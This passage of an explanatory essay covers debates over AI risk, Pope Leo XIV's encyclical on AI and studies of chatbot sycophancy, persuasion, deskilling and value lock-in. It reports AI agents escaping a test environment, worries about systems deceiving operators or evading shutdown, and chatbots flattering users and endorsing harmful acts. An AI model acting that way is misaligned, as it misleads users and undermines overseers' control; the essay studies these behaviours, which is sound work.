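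The two concerns share some remedies. Independent audits, liability and incident reporting would help with both a discriminatory hiring filter and an agent that escapes its test environment. Slower progress at the frontier, however, does nothing for an applicant whom an old, simple filter has rejected. Some remedies conflict. The reply called for companies to disclose their model designs, which may weaken a few companies' hold on the technology but can also help people who want to misuse it. In July 2026, according to Willison, Anthropic stayed out of an industry letter defending open models and stressed the danger of cyberattacks and biological attacks, while denying that it had ever sought a ban.

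### What Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found

One part of the distraction claim can be tested. If worry is a fixed quantity, people who read about AI destroying humanity should become less worried about biased software. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They preregistered the experiments, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data, so they could not quietly change the question to fit the results.

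Hoes and Gilardi showed groups of participants different news headlines, which presented AI as a catastrophic risk, dealt with its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then compared how concerned the groups were about existential risks and about immediate ones such as bias, misinformation and job loss. Overall, participants were much more concerned about the immediate risks. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms.

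This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim. The experiments averaged 3,600 people each, so a large fall in concern would have been hard to miss. *Pacing the Frontier* and its predecessors therefore probably do not make readers indifferent to discrimination just by frightening them about other risks.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about institutions. Participants could become more worried about one thing without becoming less worried about another, but a research funder who spends a million dollars on preventing rogue AI cannot spend the same money on auditing courts. Parliamentary time and newspaper space are also limited, and the experiments measured neither. Seeing a few headlines in a survey is also not much like living through years of coverage. To find out whether the letters changed the news, researchers would have to count stories about each kind of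 harm before and after the letters appeared, and separate the letters' effect from that of new products and incidents. For legislation, they would need to trace which bills and hearings displaced others.

In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went further, taking the result to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to what the data support. It accepts the finding about individuals but leaves open the questions about funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

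### How far the camps have moved

The biggest change since 2023 is that the companies have moved closer to those who wanted to slow them down. In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense, but he now wants a slower pace. Altman told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that both men's companies had welcomed the employees' appeal.

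The Future of Life Institute has also moved towards its critics. In October 2023 it published a joint letter with Encode Justice, another campaign group, calling for US policies to address both current and future harms. Its Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 warns of power concentrating in "unaccountable institutions" and refers to dignity, liberty and strong communities. That month the institute also announced a project with Florida's state agencies on a present-day concern, the harm that AI companions do to families.

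Some people have connected the two sides. Laura Weidinger, a Google researcher whose 2021 paper on the ethical and social risks of language models was cited in the pause letter, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. She called a race without assurances about governance, safety or the public interest "mindless". Company employees have also addressed concentrated state power. In 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter against loosening limits on military AI, in a dispute over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

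Concern about bias has gained much less from this than concern about power has. The reply's position on responsibility has gained some support, whether or not its argument was the cause. In 2023 the reply insisted that accountability belongs to the builders of AI and not to the artefacts, and in November 2026 Amodei wrote that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". He would send outside evaluators into the companies to check those choices. These evaluators are technical specialists, however, and his three steps give no defined role to the migrants and gig workers for whom the reply demanded a say.

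## The papal encyclical of 2026, which names all four risks

*Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"; Leo XIV, 2026), which Pope Leo XIV released on 25 May 2026, covers all four worries, which none of the open letters does. It is his first encyclical, a letter in which a pope sets out Catholic teaching. He signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's response to the industrial revolution, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). It has nearly 43,000 words, by the count in First Things' *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?*, and large parts of it are about work, schools, slavery and war.

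In the encyclical, Leo calls AI a valuable tool that needs vigilance, though some observers had expected something more hostile. Giraud, in *Beyond Anti-Modernism and Techno-Optimism*, recalled that critics were calling Leo an "anti-AI Pope" before he had published it. Leo argues from the principles of Catholic social teaching, such as the common good, solidarity and subsidiarity (the idea that decisions belong at the lowest level that can handle them). Readers who don't share these principles can still assess his factual claims, and some of his arguments don't depend on the principles.

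### Efficiency and the worth of a person

Leo discusses the loss of human values as dehumanization, in paragraphs 92 to 94, 100 and 112 to 114. He borrows the phrase "technocratic paradigm" from his predecessor, Pope Francis, to describe deciding personal, social and economic questions by efficiency, control and profit alone. If people judge everything by efficiency, they also judge one another by it, and value those who are slow, ill or old less. Leo answers that people have dignity because they exist, and that it "does not depend on a person's abilities, wealth or position in life", as quoted in NHPR's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI*.

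Leo writes that AI often makes workers adapt to the speed of machines when the machines should support the workers. A warehouse that sets its staff's pace by software may treat them as parts of a machine even if their own values stay the same. This kind of value erosion is a change in how an institution treats people, so evidence for it would come from working conditions rather than from the polls or tests of judgment that a pollster or psychologist might use.

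Leo also warns that users may mistake a chatbot for a person, and may even lose the desire to seek out other people. He adds that relying on machines for decisions encourages people to look for ready-made answers and weakens their creativity and judgment.

Leo traces both dangers to a mistaken view of human limits. He criticises transhumanism and posthumanism, which he describes as philosophies that treat progress as surpassing the human condition, including illness, disability and old age. He replies that "humanity flourishes not despite limitations, but often through them." The woman who told Pew that overcoming hardship forms our character made nearly the same point. This argument is weaker against curing a disease than against letting a chatbot write every difficult letter, because we don't learn from every limit.

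In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, Haggstrom objected to the encyclical's treatment of work. Leo wants governments to protect employment, but technology might free people from having to earn a living. Haggstrom thought Leo never properly considers whether society should be organised around wage labour, and called his argument for answering yes oversimplified and superficial. The objection has some force, because if a person's worth does not depend on what they can do, it does not obviously depend on having a job either. Leo therefore needs a further reason for defending jobs as well as incomes.

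### From concentrated power to hidden prejudice

In paragraphs 95, 108 and 109, Leo discusses the concentration of power among the few who control data, computing power and platforms. He argues that AI tends to add to the power of those who already have money, expertise and access to data. Small groups can then shape what people read and buy, and influence elections and markets.

He explains in more detail how this could work when he discusses health data. DT Next's *Pope Leo XIV's defense of humanity* quotes his warning that some actors now control the health data of whole peoples, "often collected under the pretext of aid, research or innovation". Whoever holds the records can see before others which treatments a population will need, and can use this to shape the market for them and help decide who gets medicines and investment first. Leo calls this a new face of colonialism, and wants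 individuals to be able to decide how others use their data and for whose benefit.

Leo also considers the workers at the bottom of the AI industry, who label data and filter disturbing material. The 2023 reply to the pause letter made similar complaints about data and workers. Leo goes further by including this work in a discussion of new forms of slavery, where he also asks pardon for the Church's slowness to condemn slavery.

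Leo discusses loss of control in paragraphs 98 and 105. He writes that current AI is more "cultivated" than "built", because developers create a framework within which the intelligence "grows" rather than designing every detail. As a result, even developers understand it poorly, and it becomes unclear who is responsible. For example, a doctor who follows a program's wrong advice can blame the developer, who can reply that nobody wrote the faulty rule. Leo proposes defining responsibility at every stage, from designing a system to relying on it for a particular decision.

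On bias, Leo mainly argues that a system can look neutral and still contain prejudice (paragraphs 80 and 102 to 104). A score seems impartial because no visible person chose it, but people chose the data and the goal behind it. His list of modern forms of exclusion includes invasive surveillance, communities without access to basic technologies, and groups harmed by opaque algorithms that perpetuate discrimination.

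He connects the worries most directly when he writes that power in the hands of a few "tends to become opaque and evade public oversight". He adds that development out of public view becomes distorted and leads to new dependencies, exclusions, manipulations and inequalities. Suppose a city buys software from a dominant company to rank families waiting for housing. The company keeps its method secret, so nobody outside can check whether the ranking repeats old discrimination. The clerks stop questioning the ranking because they can't see how it works, and a family with an unusual need is treated only as a low number on a list. The example involves all four worries, and secrecy makes each harder to correct.

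The chain is plausible, but it isn't the only way these harms arise. A small charity with no market power could write a biased program. The encyclical also describes two kinds of opacity, which have different remedies. A law can make a company disclose its records and methods, which would help with the secrecy that comes from power. Disclosure helps much less with a neural network that its own makers cannot interpret, and splitting the company into smaller ones would not make the network easier to interpret.

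Leo's proposed remedies include stricter national and international regulation, taxes that fall more heavily on those with greater resources, and broad participation in how AI develops. Critics on both the left and the right wanted more. Jacobin's *The Human Soul of the Fight to Control AI* (2026) argues that Leo identified structural injustices clearly, but that his critique of capitalism was less specific about institutions than those of earlier popes. A writer for UnHerd found his tone too polite and recalled Pius XI's 1931 attack on a "despotic economic dictatorship".

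### Who chooses the values of a moral machine

The encyclical's argument most relevant to AI research is in paragraph 107, where Leo argues that making AI more moral does not solve the problem if only a small group decides what counts as moral. He does not object to giving an AI moral principles, but he wants such frameworks to be discussed publicly and judged by shared criteria of social justice. Some companies train their models to follow a written set of moral principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution, and NHPR took the paragraph as an allusion to documents of this kind.

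The argument can be put in four steps:

1. A developer can train a model to follow moral principles, at least to some degree.
2. Somebody has to choose the principles, and decide what they mean when they conflict.
3. If a few people at a few companies do this, their choices influence the answers that millions of others receive.
4. A model may therefore do exactly what its makers intend and still impose a morality that its users had no part in choosing.

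None of this depends on Catholic belief. If a user asks an AI whether to put an ageing parent in a care home, the answer may favour independence over family duty. One such answer is only an opinion, but an AI that favours independence in every answer, across countries with very different ideas about family, has a kind of influence that no newspaper columnist has ever had.

Alignment is still necessary under this argument, because if developers cannot reliably give a model any values, it makes little difference how many people chose them. Wider participation also has problems. A majority may choose principles that treat a minority badly, and a compromise among many traditions may be too vague to guide a model in a hard case, which leaves the decision to the company's staff. Leo's reference to social justice suggests that he would not accept every majority decision, but someone would then have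 to judge which ones are just.

The same question applies to how the Church produced the encyclical. At the launch, Leo said it came from listening deeply to scientists, political leaders, parents and teachers. Jacobin's reviewer replied that Leo had not continued the broad consultation Francis had begun, and that the text was weaker as a result. If the criticism is right, it doesn't refute paragraph 107, but it suggests that people who sincerely want wide participation can find it hard to arrange, and that listening to people is different from giving them a vote.

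### Abdicated judgment and disobedient machines

Leo and AI safety researchers mean different things by losing control. He mainly worries that people and institutions will give up their judgment, as the housing clerks do. The software works as the vendor intended, and the clerks could overrule it if they still had the confidence and the authority. Bengio and colleagues would call this passive loss of control. Many researchers worry more about a system that acts against its operators, for instance by hiding what it is doing or evading attempts to stop it. In July 2026, less than two months after the encyclical came out, OpenAI's agents did something closer to this when they escaped a test environment.

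The two problems call for different precautions. Naming a responsible official gives that person a reason to check the software's recommendations. It also establishes who is to blame if something goes wrong, but it does little to stop a system that can deceive the official. To guard against deception, developers need secure test environments, ways of detecting it and a reliable way to shut the system down. Leo's call for "rigorous evaluation" would help with both problems, and so would his acceptance that people may sometimes need to adopt AI more slowly. But *Pacing the Frontier* concerns slower development of more capable models, which is different from slower adoption by, for example, hospitals and courts.

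Leo wants to "disarm" AI and prevent it from "dominating humanity". The domination he fears is by people using AI, although his wording could be mistaken for a warning about a machine takeover. He explains disarming as freeing AI from a mentality of armed competition that is economic and cognitive as well as military. Just Tech's *The Pope's Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI* also reads the phrase as a call to give up the pursuit of domination for geopolitical or commercial power.

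Leo discusses machines that act by themselves in war in a part of chapter five on weapons and AI. He wants the strictest ethical limits on military AI, with human beings responsible for any lethal action, decisions that investigators can trace afterwards, and new international law on automated weapons. These rules limit how much people may delegate, so an autonomous drone that kills the target its commander chose would break them even though it disobeyed no one. Leo does not develop the case of an AI that pursues its own goals against its makers.

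Two critics thought this was the encyclical's most serious gap. Haggstrom would forgive the pages on wage labour for the sake of an alliance against big technology companies, but not the lack of any discussion of the existential risk from a misaligned superintelligent AI. *What the Pope got wrong*, a review in Transformer, criticised Leo for not engaging with companies' own view that they are building something more like a new species than a tool. It argued that the Vatican had done better in *Antiqua et Nova*, its document of January 2025, which discussed catastrophic risk and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work.

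A participant in the forum discussion *RTMH Pope Leo's Magnifica Humanitas on AI* suggested a theological reason for the omission, that an AI takeover is hard to reconcile with the Second Coming of Christ. *Antiqua et Nova* is evidence against this, since the Vatican wrote about catastrophe in it only sixteen months earlier. Another participant was surprised that Leo used the idea that AI is grown, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had made prominent in their 2025 book on extinction, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from this idea that an AI system may end up with goals nobody wanted, while Leo concludes that people will stop taking responsibility for the system, and both conclusions may be true.

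The two dangers can also make each other worse. An institution whose staff have stopped questioning its software would be slow to notice if the software began to deceive them. Arizona State University's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025) compared *Antiqua et Nova* with an AI safety report. It described one as concerned with internal crises and the other with external threats, and argued that the dangers are not separate.

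### Olah at the launch, and the wider reception

The Vatican invited Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, to speak when Leo presented the encyclical. An Associated Press report carried by PBS the week before, *Pope Leo XIV to launch his first encylical* (2026), suggested that Olah's presence could make AI a new point of friction with the Trump administration. Brian Green, a technology ethicist quoted in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Why is AI Company Anthropic Helping Launch Pope Leo XIV's Encyclical?*, thought Olah was "probably the right person" to choose from the industry.

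Olah (2026) began *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* by conceding that every leading AI laboratory, including his own, works under pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing, among them commercial survival, geopolitics, pride and ambition. He therefore wanted critics whom those incentives could not sway. He agreed with Leo that developers grow AI models rather than engineering them like aeroplanes, and said that choosing a model's character was a question for religion, philosophy and society at large.

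He then named three subjects on which he wanted the Church's help. The first was the global poor. He said AI may displace labour on a very large scale while a few wealthy countries develop it, and no mechanism exists for sharing the gains worldwide. The second was what a flourishing life would look like once AI is everywhere. The third was the nature of the models. His research team, which studies their internal structure, had found evidence of introspection and of internal states that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief. He said he did not know what this meant.

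Olah and Leo differed on the third subject. A state that functionally mirrors fear affects behaviour as fear does, but this leaves open whether the model feels anything. Leo opposes treating AI as a person because it has no body and does not grow inwardly through experience. The Decoder's *At the launch of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical* was also sceptical of Olah, and treated his hints that models are more than statistical systems as typical of Anthropic's brand.

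Olah's concession about incentives drew more agreement. The Next Web's *From the Vatican stage* reported that no leader of a major AI firm had made the argument from such a prominent platform. Wagman (2026), in *Pope and Anthropic Agree AI Companies Cannot Govern Alone*, compared it with Amodei's statement that the next tier of risk is "actually AI companies themselves", and asked what the two institutions knew that governments did not. But the agreement between the Pope and Anthropic has limits. Olah asked for outside critics and for more people to push events in a better direction. A company can invite both and still write its model's principles alone, which would not be enough under paragraph 107.

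Other readers disagreed over whether AI was the encyclical's real subject. *A.I. and the human person* (Massaro, 2026), a theologian's assessment, credited Leo with measured judgments about the technology's promises and risks. A round-up in The Catholic Herald (2026) cited TechCrunch's view that AI was "the hook" for older problems such as labour, dependency and power. That may be why Leo could cover all four worries when the open letters did not. He was applying existing teaching about work, justice and the person to a new technology, and he needed no co-signatories.

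## Loss of human values: what studies of AI users have found

In studies of AI users, researchers have begun to test the factual part of Pope Leo's claim that relying on machines for decisions weakens people's judgment. Their results are hard to compare because "loss of human values" covers at least four separate claims.

Machines may act without human values, as when a chatbot reassures a man that he was right to deceive his wife. Users may let AI make judgments for them, or come to judge differently because of it. A population's values and ways of expressing them may become more alike, even if every member still thinks for themselves. One set of values may also become locked in, meaning very hard to change. Any of these can happen without the others. A chatbot with admirable values could still leave its users out of practice at moral reasoning, and a fashion can make people write alike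 for ten years and then pass. The dehumanization that Leo described is a separate concern, a change in how institutions treat people.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots' moral advice with people's in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where forum users had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, 11 leading models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. The researchers also tested the models on statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Of the answers that took a clear position, 47% endorsed the act.

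This excessive agreement is usually called sycophancy. Reddit voters are not a moral authority, and developers have since replaced many of the models studied, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next but has not disappeared. Still, a model that sides half the time with people the forum judged to be in the wrong is giving advice that most people on the forum would not give.

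Cheng and colleagues also tested how such advice affects the people who receive it, in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either flattering or not. Afterwards, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the other participants did, and about half a point less willing to apologise or put things right. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants only imagined being the person at fault. Making the answer sound less human did not weaken the effect, and neither did telling people whether an AI or a person had written it.

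This is strong evidence that a chatbot's agreement can affect how people judge their own behaviour. However, the live experiment compared two chatbots and had no group that skipped the conversation, so the difference could come from flattery making people more certain, frank advice making them less certain, or both. A loyal friend might also have taken their side. The researchers measured intentions straight after the chat, so we don't know who later apologised.

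Participants preferred the flattering chatbot, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Developers who train models on users' ratings may therefore be rewarding flattery, even if they don't want to.

### Handing over judgment in everyday use

Experiments show that AI use can lead to a loss of human values, but not how often this happens. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of such a loss in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic.

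One study describes a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. It gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, which distorts a belief. The AI might instead pressure them into putting economic needs ahead of what they really care about. Or the person, short of time, might ask the AI to draft a public comment and submit one that misstates their position.

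A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to one of these distortions. They compare this potential to a doctor's influence over a patient, which can do harm but usually doesn't if the doctor acts in the patient's interest.

A small model first screened out conversations, such as technical help, where distortion was unlikely. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from none to severe for each kind of distortion. For value judgments, "mild" meant that the user occasionally asked for the AI's opinion, "moderate" that the AI became the arbiter of right and wrong, and "severe" that the user systematically outsourced moral judgment. The table combines rates from the paper and from Anthropic's summary of it. The last column covers conversations with signs that a distortion had actually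 happened, such as a user regretting having sent a message Claude wrote.

| Kind of distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe cases are rare, but chatbots have many users. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At the rate in the table, about 48,000 of those would involve severe outsourcing of moral judgment. The risk also depends on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

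In the relationship conversations, users asked questions such as "am I wrong", and Claude labelled their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" without asking what the users wanted from the relationship. Some users had it write all their romantic messages, choose the emojis and tell them how many hours to wait before replying. A few later wrote "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent. Anthropic stresses that the users asked for all this, and says they gave up their judgment voluntarily and Claude complied.

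The researchers found no sign in this sample that anyone's value judgments had changed against their own values. This is the empty cell in the table, and it matters most for the worry about values. They did find signs that people had adopted false beliefs and taken actions they regretted. Changes in value judgments may well have happened unseen, because the researchers could detect one only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. But the figure of 1 in 2,100 is for people who relied heavily on Claude's moral verdicts, and some of them may have agreed with those verdicts anyway.

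The estimates have other weaknesses. They come from one company's users, and another chatbot may attract different people and answer them differently. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they couldn't follow the same person over several months. They also used an Anthropic model to grade conversations with Anthropic models. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Severe cases are so rare that if the grader wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 10,000 as severe, those errors would make up about a fifth of the severe cases for value judgments.

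The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than average. They approved less often than average when there were signs that they had acted against their values, but people who had adopted false beliefs remained satisfied. A company that relies on these ratings will miss people who have been misled and haven't noticed. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This may be because the people leaving ratings changed, or because users became more willing to discuss personal problems.

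### Persuasion, and how long it lasts

AI users may also change their minds on questions they never meant to let a chatbot decide. In the experiment reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 participants rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments and four with a neutral one. The first chatbot made judgments stricter or more lenient, as intended, by about 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations (psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect). Two weeks later, the shift had grown to 1.0 to 2.1 standard deviations. The neutral chatbot did not shift judgments, and participants did not notice that the other one was trying to persuade them.

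If this finding is right, a short chat can change users' moral judgments without their knowing it. But 53 people is a small sample, and persuasion usually fades, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran far larger experiments, with 6,923 people in all. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win cash prizes. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. In a separate test with real money, AI persuaded people to give about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus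 to the charity Save the Children, while professional fundraisers persuaded them to give 7 pence more.

The AI's advantage came mostly from how much it could write. When the researchers limited the length and speed of its messages to human levels, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

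Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. This is better evidence of how long the effects last than the two-week moral study, although changes in policy opinions may fade faster than changes in moral judgments. It suggests that one conversation seldom has much lasting effect. But many people talk to a chatbot every day, and nobody in these experiments talked to the same persuasive AI daily for months.

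A four-week randomised experiment by Fang and colleagues came closer to regular use. According to the summary in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), the assigned conditions made no significant difference. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but this may be because lonely people turn to chatbots more often.

### Whether people keep the skill they hand over

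The loss of human abilities, the most common worry in Pew's open answers, is easier to measure than a loss of values, because researchers can take the AI away and see how people perform. In the best-known example, from 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies (examinations of the bowel with a camera) at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to mark possible growths on the screen. They looked only at examinations done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

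Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this an early signal and gives reasons for caution. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the second group of patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the season may have affected the result. The statistical range for the fall is also wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The review found no other direct evidence of lost skill, though Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied the question in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, using a prospective trial, which follows doctors forward in time.

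Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately, sense what matters to them or act on their values. Moral judgment is clearly such a skill. To test whether it declines with disuse, as doctors' ability to spot adenomas may have, researchers could give regular chatbot users a new moral problem to work out alone. The studies of moral advice described above did not do this.

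### How values could become alike and then stay that way

AI use can make a population more uniform even if no user regrets it. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 118 people from India and the United States to write on culturally specific subjects, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions saved the Americans more effort than the Indians, and they made the Indian participants' writing more Western in both content and style. This is evidence of a change in expression, not necessarily in values, since someone can accept a suggested phrase about a festival and still celebrate the festival as before. Values could be affected if people later learn their own customs from text that others wrote with the same assistant. Such cultural change can also be part of gradual disempowerment, a wider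 loss of human influence.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how a sameness of views might become permanent. Developers train models on what people write and prefer. People then consult the models, adopt some of what they read, and write and rate answers accordingly. Developers train the next model on this material as if it were independent evidence of what people think. Users likewise treat the model as an outside authority, although it is partly repeating their own views. Developers and users both count the same opinions twice, so confidence rises although nobody has learned anything new.

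In their mathematical model, a group consists of one AI and a number of users who talk only to the AI. Whether the group can correct its mistakes depends on the strength of the loop:

strength of the loop = number of users × AI's trust in each user × users' trust in the AI

A trust of 1 means giving the other's view the same weight as one's own, and a trust of 0 means ignoring it. If the strength is 1 or less, the group's beliefs eventually reach the truth. If it is above 1, they settle on something false, and new evidence can't change them because the repeated opinions outweigh it.

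This example uses invented numbers and a simpler version of the model, in which users receive no new evidence. A hundred users rate how often adult children should care for ageing parents at home, from 0 (never) to 10 (always). Each starts with one unit of confidence in their own view. The AI gives each user's view a weight of 0.1, so it begins with 100 × 0.1 × 1 = 10 units of confidence in the group's average.

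1. If users give the AI a weight of 0.2, the strength of the loop is 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2. Each user adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 units to their own one, and now has 3.
2. The AI learns from the users again and reaches 100 × 0.1 × 3 = 30 units. Each user adds 0.2 × 30 = 6 to their original one, and has 7.
3. The users' original opinions now make up only a seventh of what they believe. The rest is the group's average, which the AI has passed back to them.

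Suppose one user starts at 8 and another at 2. The table shows what happens to them in this strong loop and in a weak one, where users give the AI a weight of only 0.05 and the strength is 0.5.

| Round | Confidence, strong loop | Gap between the two users | Confidence, weak loop | Gap between the two users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 6.0 | 1 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.9 | 1.75 | 3.4 |
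| 3 | 15 | 0.4 | 1.88 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 31 | 0.2 | 1.94 | 3.1 |

In the strong loop, the two users almost agree after four rounds and are 31 times as confident as when they started, although neither has heard a new argument. In the weak loop, their confidence never quite doubles and they remain about 3 points apart.

The condition looks easy to meet, because with 100 users it takes trust of only slightly more than 0.1 on each side. Qiu and colleagues warn against assuming that it always holds for millions of users, since people give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The model also leaves out things that could break the loop, such as conversations between users. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking as another. Their proof is about estimating a quantity with a true value. Moral questions may not have one, so for values the model explains how a view could become fixed, but it can't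 be used to judge whether that view is mistaken.

They also simulated the loop with 100 artificial users, all run on one small language model, which debated four topics from another Reddit forum. Over 200 rounds, the users converged on views near one extreme or the other. This shows that the mechanism can work in ordinary language, but it is weak evidence about people, because copies of the same model may agree more readily than people and the researchers told the artificial users how much to trust the authority.

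The real-world evidence is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models. They measured the variety of ideas in the messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. On these subjects, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to the older GPT-3.5. By their main measure, the trend also turned downwards at each of three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, as the hypothesis predicts. But when they followed the most active individual users, the estimated effect was negative on all six measures and statistically significant on only two. They call the evidence early-stage. Messages to a chatbot are also an imperfect guide to values, because a person may ask about fewer moral subjects without changing their opinions.

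### Telling erosion from ordinary moral change

Values have always changed with technology. Printing spread arguments that rulers and churches wanted to suppress, and the contraceptive pill changed what many people thought about sex and marriage. Many people who lived through such changes saw them as decline, but their grandchildren often disagreed. Some change is clearly improvement. Qiu and colleagues give slavery as an example of a harmful belief that a population can settle on, and a society that shielded its values from every new influence might have kept it. A decline in the diversity of values is not always a loss either, since few people regret that hardly anyone now defends slavery.

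AI can also introduce people to views they would not otherwise hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, in an earlier version (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), found that the non-flattering chatbot was more likely than the flattering one to mention the other person in a quarrel and that person's point of view. Someone whose friends always agree with them might get a fairer account of the other side from such a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasive AI could leave citizens better informed and help small charities compete with richer ones. They add that this depends on whether the AI is more accurate than the campaigning it replaces, and accuracy varied widely between the models they tested.

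These are good reasons not to count every change in users' values as erosion, but they don't show that AI's influence is harmless. Printing spread many competing views, while a few companies' models now answer hundreds of millions of people in private. To tell erosion from other changes, we have to look at how a change came about and what people can still do afterwards.

One sign of ordinary moral change is that people still accept their new view after learning how they came to it and hearing the best case against it. The users who wrote "it wasn't me" no longer accepted theirs. This test is not enough by itself, because the people who adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement were mostly content with them.

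It also matters whether people were responding to good reasons. In the 53-person experiment, the chatbot could make participants' judgments stricter or more lenient, depending on its instructions. This suggests that they were following the chatbot more than the merits of the case. But a skilled human advocate can often argue either side too, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people who made more claims were also more persuasive. A fair test would therefore compare AI advice with human advice as well as with no advice.

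A shift in a population's values looks more like lock-in than an ordinary, reversible change of opinion if minority views disappear and new arguments stop changing people's minds.

Testing this would take a long experiment. Researchers could randomly assign people to a chatbot that gives moral verdicts, a chatbot that asks users what they value, a human adviser or no adviser. After a year, participants could solve new moral problems alone and say whether they stand by the views they had changed. Companies that run chatbots are best placed to do this, but Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could run randomised experiments without a company's help by using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

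## Bias: court risk scores and automated hiring

Bias, unlike the loss of human values, often shows up in records of past decisions. The hard part is deciding which differences between groups are unfair. There are several reasonable standards of fairness, and a dispute over court software in Florida made it widely known that a tool can meet one and fail another.

### The dispute over COMPAS

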